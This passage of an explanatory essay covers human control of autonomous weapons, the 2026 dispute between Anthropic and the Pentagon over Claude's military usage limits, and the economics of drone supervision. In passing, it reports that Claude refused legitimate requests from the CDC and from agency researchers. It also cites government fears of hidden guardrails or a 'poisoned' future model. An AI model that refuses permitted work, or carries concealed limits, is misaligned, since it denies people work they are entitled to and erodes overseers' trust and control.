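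The supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions and the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They would avoid Russia's veto, but the United States and Russia probably would not join. Such a treaty could still restrain the many countries that buy weapons or may soon build them. It would do less for people attacked by states that stayed out, and those states' own policies would remain the main limit on their weapons.

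### Does military competition weaken human direction?

Many treaty supporters fear that rivalry will gradually weaken these national policies. If one side's weapons react in two seconds and the other side waits 20 seconds for an officer's approval, the slower side may lose. Each government could then drop supervision, even if both would prefer to keep it.

In a simple game, two states each get 3 points if both keep human supervision of their weapons and 2 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that state gets 4 and its rival gets 1. Each state does better by dropping supervision whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 2 points instead of 3. A treaty might help, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. That would be difficult, because a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

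The best evidence that governments reason this way is the American targeting doctrine of April 2026, which says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The argument therefore appears in an official document as well as in campaigners' warnings. The 90-day deadline for revising the directive also supports this reading, though the stated reason for the deadline is the pace of AI rather than any rival's behaviour.

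However, that claim is hedged with "may" and appears in a chapter on the future. The Pentagon denies that its AI selects targets autonomously today, and no published reporting shows that it has dropped a particular safeguard because of a rival's actions. Governments that resist a treaty may also have other motives, including a general dislike of outside rules.

The scores in the game are also disputable. Unsupervised weapons can shoot down friendly aircraft or start a fight nobody wanted. If a state loses 2 points to such accidents whenever it drops supervision, it gets 2 points when it alone drops supervision and nothing when both states do. Each state then does better by keeping supervision, whatever its rival does. Commanders who remember the Patriot accidents have selfish reasons to want weapons they can stop. Whether a state gains by dropping supervision therefore depends largely on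 how often fast, unsupervised weapons fail compared with how often slower, supervised ones lose, and armed forces rarely publish either figure.

Rivals can also discuss limits. According to Antena 3, the United States said that Presidents Xi and Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in the same week as the Geneva conference. The same account lists Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, although few countries face stronger military pressure to automate. Supporting a treaty during talks is easy, and it doesn't show that Ukraine would accept strict limits while Russia refused them.

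Public opinion may add to the pressure. In survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups might do so. Support also rose when the weapons would protect American troops. Relying on public revulsion is therefore risky for campaigners, because people's answers depend on the situation described, and governments can describe situations that raise support.

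Competition is most likely to weaken human supervision during an attack, when even a short delay can matter. It gives commanders much less reason to skip the decisions people make beforehand, such as where a weapon may search and when it must stop. A government under pressure to move fast could keep those limits and give up only the approval of individual shots. The larger risk, which worried Gallego, is that the government also rushes testing and legal review.

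### Does safer war make war easier to start?

The other political argument, which Heller found most persuasive, is that safer and more precise weapons make governments more willing to go to war. In resolution 80/57 of 2025, the UN General Assembly mentioned a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers of autonomous weapons. It also acknowledged that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. The resolution is evidence of what governments worry about, but it doesn't establish whether the danger is real.

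The argument holds only if voters dislike casualties, leaders care what voters think, and the weapons reduce expected losses. Johns and Davies's experiments support the claim that voters dislike civilian deaths, in two Western countries. They don't show that leaders base decisions about war on voters' views, and leaders who don't face free elections may care much less about those views.

Evidence of how low risk to soldiers affects leaders' decisions is easier to find after a war has started. A 1973 American law requires the president to end the use of armed forces in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves it. The bombing of Libya passed that limit in May 2011, and in June the Obama administration told Congress that the operation didn't amount to "hostilities" under the law. Its reasons included the absence of American ground troops and of any serious threat of American casualties.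 Low risk to soldiers thus helped a president avoid a vote. The campaign used piloted aircraft as well as drones, so this excuse doesn't depend on autonomy, but more capable uncrewed weapons would let presidents use it more often.

Low risk to a country's own personnel can also help its leaders hold back. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said the expected deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have found it much harder to hold back.

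Governments also start wars without weapons that keep their own soldiers safe. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with a large army of soldiers and has accepted enormous losses. An attacker that uses drones can also misjudge the risk, because an enemy who can't hit the drones' operators may hit bases, ships or cities instead. The same weapons help defenders, who can inflict heavier losses on an invader without having as many soldiers. Whether better weapons make war more likely overall depends partly on whether they help attackers more than defenders.

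A good test would compare similar crises in which leaders did and did not have a low-risk way to attack. The results would still be hard to interpret, because governments buy weapons for the wars they expect to fight. For now, the claim is fairly persuasive for raids and short bombing campaigns, where fear of losing a crew can determine whether leaders attack. It is weak for invasions, which still require governments to send troops.

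Legislatures could address the risk without waiting for better evidence. They could decide which operations require a vote by how much force a government uses against others, instead of how much danger its own soldiers face. A month of bombing by uncrewed aircraft would then need the same approval as a month of bombing by crewed aircraft.

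## How companies limit or enable military use of their technology

Private companies write much of the software that finds targets for bombing campaigns. A company can influence the use of force by refusing to supply a product and by how it designs the products it does supply. Its influence depends heavily on whether it can still access the software after delivery.

### What a supplier can do

Suppose a company makes the software that the munitions over the valley use to recognise rocket launchers. The company can affect what the munitions do in several ways, some of which work only while a munition has a link to the company.

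| Means | How it works | On a weapon with no link to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer promises to use the software only in certain ways | The promise still binds the customer, but nothing in the weapon enforces it |
| Usage policy | The company publishes a list of forbidden uses, and customers agree to it | The same, and the company may never learn of a breach |
| Model refusals | Training makes a model decline certain requests | They still work, unless the customer retrains the model or finds a way around them |
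| Design defaults | The software arrives with a threshold, a time limit or a list of target types already set | They still work until someone with access changes them |
| Updates | A new version changes what the software recognises or allows | They stop, and the weapon keeps the version it has |
| On-site engineers | Company staff install, tune and repair the system | Their earlier settings remain, but they can't change anything in flight |
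| Withdrawal of service | The company closes an account or stops hosting the software | It has no effect on copies already installed |

A company can lose control of its software after supplying it to the military, even when the software doesn't run on a weapon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the American military uses Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security work. After delivering the model, Anthropic can't see users' requests, alter the model or shut it down. One safeguard gives each request a risk score, but it can't block requests and Anthropic can't read the scores. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the military and its cloud providers test before the military approves it. Anthropic therefore has to rely on the military to keep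 its promise to follow the usage policy.

A company that forbids no military uses can still influence who is killed through its software's default settings. Defaults get less attention than refusals but may matter more, because busy people leave them unchanged, as the Patriot crews did with their automatic settings. If the company delivers its launcher software with a threshold of 0.9 and nobody changes it, an engineer who has never heard of the valley has decided how bad it is to hit a farm truck.

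Language models can refuse requests, but the image classifier in a munition only scores pictures and receives no requests that it could refuse. Its maker could, however, leave out the ability to recognise people. Language models can also refuse some legitimate requests, as the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, found in 2025 when it used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, which later became evidence against the company in court.

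### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

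That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Over the winter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Anthropic had concluded from its testing that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He wrote in January that the limits reflected how the models fail and weren't meant to second-guess the department's expertise. The company also said that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its deeply held values. The department therefore had some reason to wonder whether the objection was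 about reliability, and should lapse once the model was good enough, or was one of principle that might never lapse.

The department objected to any supplier limiting it beyond what the law requires. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Michael later complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He said its leaders had suggested at a meeting in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policies, but an officer who had to call a company during an operation would be right to object. The court mentions no particular weapon in its order that the department wanted Claude to control, so the two sides seem to have been arguing mainly about who decides how the military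 may use Claude.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without its restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

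At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That would have barred a military uniform maker from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces reportedly fought it with a version of Maven that included Claude.

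The department made the designation official on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael that called Anthropic hostile. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March. According to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the administration then removed the labels and took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude.

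On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law in her case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin stressed that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

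The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In a 17 March declaration, Michael said Anthropic might shut Claude off mid-operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions, and by summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. They conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

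In Washington, by contrast, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 law behind the designation covers interference by "any person", and that the majority read it as requiring no hostile intent. The majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never altered the model again.

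The different laws explain much of the disagreement, but the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for its punishment, whereas the appeals court found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term and that its advocacy played no part.

Some of the appeals court's evidence looks thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two grounds: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The record in Lin's court contains a weaker account of the second ground, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned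 a use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. Michael's own memo said that the existing terms clearly allowed the use.

The majority's argument about training is better. The department tests each model before approving it, and Lin thought the government had given no reason to consider this inadequate. But testers can find only the refusals they think to look for. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, said at the hearing in May that AI would be "totally different" three months later. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that his colleague Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". However, these worries apply to every supplier's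 models, and they also support Anthropic's original point, because a model too unpredictable to rely on in an operation also seems too unpredictable to choose whom to kill without supervision.

Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge, would have required malicious intent under the 2018 law too. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

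For now, Lin's injunction blocks the designation under the older law, but the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its contracts, and it had set a deadline of 30 September to end all work that involves Anthropic. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business has no legal effect, and the government conceded in court that no statute supported it.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did

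OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI says the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, except that they may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This condition is weaker than it sounds because the department's own directive permits autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite it. Anthropic's limit would not have changed with department policy.

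OpenAI put more weight on technical arrangements. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software running and have engineers with security clearances involved. If this works as described, OpenAI may have more practical control than Anthropic ever had. A model that runs only in the cloud can't operate on a munition that has lost its radio link, but it could still choose targets for a drone that has one. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the customer, dismissed the arrangements as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Outsiders can't inspect the arrangements to see who is right.

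Google's reported terms give it less control. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose on classified systems. The contract reportedly says the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

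In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. Two of its executives said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. The new principles refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but no longer rule out weapons. A company can drop such a promise at any time without anyone else's consent.

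A supplier can disable a military's access to its services while it still hosts them, as Microsoft did with some services in 2025. In August of that year, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Their sources said the unit had used the recordings to help choose targets in Gaza. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it checked its own business records, not the customer's files, and found support for parts of the story. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services but continued its other work for the Israeli military.

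Microsoft could do this because the unit depended on its computers, but the company acted only after journalists told it what the unit was doing. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth argues that the president and the American people decide what their armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement carried by WFMD that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems. Both have a point. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. If a dozen suppliers each attached their own conditions, an officer might have to check all of them before a strike, and the conditions could change when a company got a new owner. A supplier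 could also use its limits to obstruct a defensive war that most voters support.

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He claimed only the right not to supply something. An open refusal before a sale is not a veto, because the government can still pursue the same purpose with other software.

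The word fits better when a company can shut off its technology while it is in use, or hides limits inside the product. Lawfare describes the government's fear of undisclosed guardrails that enforce a company's private morality. Nobody has shown that Claude contains any, but hidden limits would be very hard to defend because officers couldn't plan around them and voters couldn't debate them.

Some people go further and want companies to act as a check on governments. Their case is strongest where other checks are weak. "All lawful uses" restrains a government very little when its own lawyers interpret the law, and Senator Gallego could only ask Hegseth questions. Engineers may also know about faults that ministers don't. Elections give no voice to the people weapons are used against. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, whose calls the unit recorded, can't vote in Israel's elections. Companies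 also sell to governments that nobody elected, so they can't defer to every customer.

It is still odd to rely on companies to protect the public interest. Their principles can change quickly, as Google's did, and a company allowed to refuse military work on grounds of conscience could also refuse for commercial reasons and present them as moral ones. Executives also refuse months in advance and, unlike Orwell, never see the people they might be sparing.

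The most defensible rule is probably that a supplier may state its limits openly before a sale and refuse to sell if the customer won't accept them, but may not interfere secretly or during an operation. If the supplier refuses, the government may buy elsewhere. A legislature might reasonably compel a company to help in a war for national survival, but that differs from punishing it for refusing. The appeals court's ruling makes such punishment easier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government can potentially use the 2018 law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

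Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former security officials supported Anthropic by asking the full court to rehear its case, as did a group of Catholic theologians, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). A think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats AI poses to the world, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

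### Do company limits change what armed forces do?

The record so far suggests that when a company refuses military work, the work mostly moves elsewhere. Other companies continued Maven after Google left, and it grew into the system used against Iran. OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The Israeli unit reportedly had another place to store its recordings.

Even if each company is likely to refuse a job, the government can probably find one that will accept it. If five companies could do the job and each independently had a 70 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only 17 percent of the time. Real companies watch one another, though, and seeing Anthropic punished probably makes the others less likely to refuse. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply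 Risk Ban* (2026). Solidarity could instead make companies more likely to refuse, and employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers still signed agreements with the government.

A supplier has some leverage because replacing it takes time and may leave the military with a worse model. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. But a company that refuses a task because its model is unreliable may leave the task to a rival whose model is even less reliable. Refusals can also delay military use and draw public attention. Without this dispute, few people outside the Pentagon would have known that it wanted "any lawful use" in every AI contract.

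Even when the military obeys a company's limit, people may have little control over targeting. Anthropic banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, but the ban evidently didn't stop Claude from helping to pick targets for people to approve. If staff approved some of those targets in seconds without looking at the evidence, human direction was very weak even though nobody broke Anthropic's rule. To cover such cases, a supplier would have to set conditions on how people review targets, for instance by designing the software so that an officer can't approve a strike until someone has checked the building against a recent map. The department could test that design and decide openly whether to buy it. Congress could go further and require it of every supplier, so that the department couldn't avoid it by changing companies.

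## How cost, production and investment affect human direction

If an officer had to check every building against a recent map, each strike would take longer and cost more. Armed forces that buy drones by the hundred thousand have reasons to avoid the extra time and expense, even when nobody intends to weaken human direction.

### Why autonomy pays

The price of a drone matters less to an army than its cost per hit, which is the price divided by the probability of hitting. Take an illustration in which a $500 drone hits 20 percent of the time. The army uses five drones for each hit and spends $2,500. If a $1,000 drone with automatic guidance hits 70 percent of the time, each hit costs about $1,430. The army could pay up to $1,750 for the guided drone before the cheap one became the better buy. (These hit rates resemble the unconfirmed estimates from Ukraine.)

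Guidance also saves pilots' time. The cheap drone needs five flights for each hit and the guided one needs about 1.4, so the same pilots can make about three and a half times as many hits. Pilots are also hard to replace because each side targets the other's. Ukraine buys medium-range drones partly to destroy enemy drone crews, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026).

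Jamming adds to the demand for autonomy, but armies can also defeat jamming by steering drones through optical fibre. Most small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by video over a radio link. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) describes a Ukrainian-designed drone that replaces this link with up to 20 kilometres of trailing optical fibre. With no radio signal to jam, the pilot can steer all the way to the target. The drone won the Pentagon's first drone contest with 99.3 points out of 100.

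An army worried only about jamming could therefore buy fibre-optic drones and keep a person in control. But each of these drones still needs its own pilot, so autonomy is most attractive when an army faces both jamming and a shortage of pilots.

The software doesn't need expensive hardware. Gupta and Reddie (2026) write in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine runs small AI models on drones with computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip.

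### Prices and production

Ukraine planned to order 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025 and to spend more than 110 billion hryvnias on drones, according to Новини.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны*. If that money paid for all the FPVs and other drones too, the average FPV cost no more than about $600. American prices are much higher. The Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program aims to cut the price of a small attack drone from $5,000 to about $3,000, MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* reports. The larger LUCAS attack drone, which American forces used against Iran, costs around $35,000, according to Thubron's *After losing about $1 billion in Reaper drones over Iran*.

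The table applies the two illustrative hit rates to these prices.

| Drone | Price | Cost per hit at 20% | Cost per hit at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV, 2025 | $600 at most | $3,000 | $860 |
| American small drone, later target | $3,000 | $15,000 | $4,290 |
| American small drone, first target | $5,000 | $25,000 | $7,140 |
| LUCAS | $35,000 | $175,000 | $50,000 |

A $3,000 American drone would have to hit every time to match the cost per hit of a $600 drone that hits once in five attempts. The United States therefore has even more reason than Ukraine to pay for guidance. LUCAS drones are still cheap compared with the Reaper, which can cost up to $50 million, enough to buy more than 1,400 of them. American forces lost about two dozen Reapers over Iran.

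Figures for Ukrainian production vary because some measure what factories could make and others what the government plans to buy. In January 2026 Ukraine's security council put capacity at more than 8 million FPVs a year from over 160 companies, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). In June, Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026) relayed a report in The Times that Ukraine planned to make 7 million drones of all types that year, of which more than 65 percent, or about 4.6 million, would be FPVs. By October, the defence ministry's FPV contracts for 2026 were already 54 percent above the total for all of 2025, according to UA.News.

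General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, told The Times that Ukraine was using between 1.7 and 2 FPV drones for every Russian one. He has an interest in sounding confident, and the ratio doesn't show how many drones Russia makes or what it pays for them.

The American programme is much smaller and has had trouble getting started. It aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027. According to Tech Times, the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 of the first 30,000 by June 2026, and only one company had finished its order, though a Pentagon official quoted by MeriTalk said all 30,000 had been ordered. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported in August that parts shortages were slowing deliveries. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the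 Pentagon still planned to buy about 60,000 more after a second contest.

The Pentagon has asked for far more money for autonomous weapons in general. It requested about $55 billion for fiscal 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, up from $225 million in 2026. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its directive on autonomous weapons "was not designed to contemplate". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael agreed that the directive needed updating. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, not the size of the budget.

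### What volume does to attention

Suppose four operators supervise 200 attacks an hour. Together they have 14,400 seconds of attention, or 72 seconds for each attack. If the number of attacks rises to 1,000 an hour with the same four operators, each attack gets about 14 seconds.

Even 72 seconds is an optimistic estimate, because attacks don't begin at regular intervals. Suppose they begin at random and a check takes 60 seconds on average. If the weapons attack without a check when all four operators are busy, standard queueing formulas imply that about a quarter of attacks go unchecked. If the weapons wait instead, about two-thirds of attacks are delayed, by 90 seconds on average, and some targets will get away. Someone has to choose between these settings before launch, and that choice may matter more than how carefully the operators work.

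Operators' pay is a small part of the cost of an attack. At $100 an hour, ten minutes of an operator's time costs about $17, less than 2 percent of the price of a $1,000 drone. But 200 attacks an hour with ten minutes for each would require 34 operators, instead of the four needed at about a minute each. An army would have to find and train them, and keep a working link to every weapon.

An FPV pilot today watches one drone for its whole flight, so most attacks in Ukraine still get several minutes of one person's attention. If Ukraine launched 4.6 million FPVs a year, it would launch one about every seven seconds. If one person supervised 50 attacks an hour, each attack would get far less attention than attacks do now, although a person would still be "on the loop".

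### Which safeguards cost money

Better sensors, more testing and secure links all cost money. A buyer who wants a low cost per hit will pay more readily for safeguards that also raise the weapon's hit rate than for those that don't.

Suppose, for example, that a jam-resistant link costs $300 and raises the hit rate of the $500 piloted drone from 20 to 50 percent. The cost per hit falls from $2,500 to $1,600, so the link pays for itself. Новини.LIVE reports that Ukrainian manufacturers do expect to have to build in protected links. But if the $1,000 guided drone hits 70 percent of the time with or without a link, adding one raises its cost per hit from about $1,430 to $1,860. Autonomy therefore removes the commercial reason to include the link that would let a person call off the attack.

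Looking only at cost per hit can similarly lead a buyer to reject an affordable sensor that prevents mistakes. In another invented example, an army launches 1,000 of the guided drones and gets 700 hits, 70 of them on the wrong thing. A $200 sensor on each drone would make the drones break off those 70 attacks. The cost per hit would rise by a third, to about $1,900, because the army would pay more and record fewer hits. But the army would avoid 70 wrong hits for $200,000, or about $2,860 each, which is very cheap if a wrong hit means hitting a family in a car.

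American officials do use a measure of this kind. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, helps run the drone programme. Its director, Owen West (2026), testified to Congress that one of its aims was to "dramatically reduce cost-per-kill". One of the unit's web pages, DIU's *10x*, has the slogan "High Volume. Low Cost. Max Lethality." Wash100 reports that with each phase of the programme the Pentagon buys more drones from fewer companies at a lower price, and that the companies bear the development costs. We can reasonably infer that a company in this position will leave out whatever the buyer doesn't reward, but that doesn't show that any company has removed a safeguard.

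Testing is different because most of its cost doesn't depend on how many drones a company makes. A $10 million test programme adds $333 to the price of each drone in an order of 30,000, but only $67 in an order of 150,000. Mass production makes testing easier to afford, provided the design stays the same. Short schedules threaten testing more than its cost does. The American contests run in six-month phases, and Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

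The second American contest, held in August, shows how much testing a short schedule allows. Operators flew 23 models 1,858 times, an average of 81 flights each. If a model completed 81 flights without a particular fault, testers could be 95 percent confident only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 3.6 percent of flights. At that rate, an order of 60,000 drones, each flown once, would have more than 2,000 faulty flights. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 flights without the fault.

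Executive Gov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* reports that the core test was whether a drone could "find, fix and finish a target", and that judges also considered operators' opinions and the companies' supply chains. It doesn't mention any score for leaving the wrong target alone, though the department can test the winners further. When a pilot steers the drone, avoiding the wrong target is mostly the pilot's job, but it depends more on the drone's software as that software takes over more of the attack.

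West also told Congress that "transparency reduces arrogance" and that his unit should measure and report its performance. If the unit had to report hits on the wrong targets alongside its cost per kill, companies would have a reason to sell the $200 sensor.

### What investors want from armed forces

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025) that venture capital investors bring their own demand for speed and scale into the armed forces, adding to the pressure from armies themselves.

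Her argument starts with how venture funds make money. They buy stakes in young companies and aim to sell them within about ten years. Most of the companies disappoint, and about 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns, so the few successes may have to grow fifty- or a hundredfold. Silicon Valley calls the pursuit of such growth "blitzscaling", putting speed ahead of efficiency even when the outcome is uncertain.

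Defence used to be a poor fit for such investors. Contracts took years, and a large arms company might pay only one or two times a start-up's valuation, compared with 10 or 15 times in software. Schwarz argues that investors therefore set out to change their customer, the armed forces. In her view, armed forces then absorb the investors' habits, including a tolerance for failure that is much more dangerous in a weapon than in a taxi app.

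She documents the earlier steps of this argument well. American venture investment in defence start-ups rose from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022. More than 50 former Pentagon officials work for venture firms, and one firm, Andreessen Horowitz, spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023. SpaceX and Palantir both sued to open contracts to competition. The Pentagon has increasingly used agreements that bypass its normal purchasing rules and come with less oversight. Its 2022 guide to prototypes recommends a "fail fast, fail cheap" approach. In Europe, venture investment in defence grew by around 130 percent in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2026).

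Schwarz infers the effects on how armed forces fight, and mostly words them as inferences. She calls it "likely" that the trend will normalise the sale of flawed AI products, which would harm civilians. She doesn't link any particular strike, or any change in the rules for using force, to an investor. She also accepts that defence might benefit from an overhaul and more agility.

War itself may explain much of the demand for speed. Ukraine's security council says FPVs appeared at the front in 2023 because artillery shells were in short supply. The United States modelled LUCAS on Iran's Shahed drone, and Iran is unlikely to have learned to build cheap weapons from Silicon Valley. Traditional arms companies have also lobbied for decades, as Schwarz acknowledges. A better test of her claim would compare weapons from venture-backed companies with similar ones from older suppliers, to see which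 had received less testing or gave operators less control. Her account of how investors changed purchasing is convincing, but until someone makes that comparison, her account of how they change the conduct of war remains a plausible warning.

### Do economic interests distort weapons controls?

Gupta and Reddie also argue that American restrictions on exporting advanced computer chips and AI models became something to bargain over because officials had never defined the "weaponization" they wanted to prevent. The government issued the rules in January 2025. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw them, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December it allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

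The reversal and the stated reasons for it are documented, but the evidence concerns chip exports, not rules about who directs a weapon. It also fits poorly with the paper's broader argument that limits on computing power do little to stop weapons because small models on modest hardware are enough. If that is right, relaxing those limits for commercial reasons may have weakened weapons control very little. The paper's warning about undefined terms could still apply elsewhere. The Pentagon does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" either, so a company that wanted a looser reading could easily argue for one.

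### What competition, budgets and stocks restrain

Competition can also make weapons more reliable. In the first American contest, 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometres, and officials quoted by Harper say the new drones are also cheaper. The two results aren't quite comparable, because the first counts individual drones and the second counts models. They still suggest improvement, and a drone that reliably reaches its target is less likely to fall on something else on the way. But companies improved range because the contest rewarded it. They would probably compete just as hard to avoid hitting the wrong targets if orders depended on that.

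The Pentagon could make a recall link compulsory, just as it now bars Chinese motors and battery packs. Forsal.pl's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom* (2026) reports that the programme's manager told Reuters the "vast majority" of drones bought before the ban probably contained Chinese motors.

A tighter budget could leave the United States with less force overall but a larger share of it autonomous. Much of the Pentagon's planned spending on autonomous systems depends on a separate $350 billion bill, which senior Republican senators have said they won't pass. Without it, "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast," Michael said, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that if the bill fails, he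 would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect the cheap autonomous ones.

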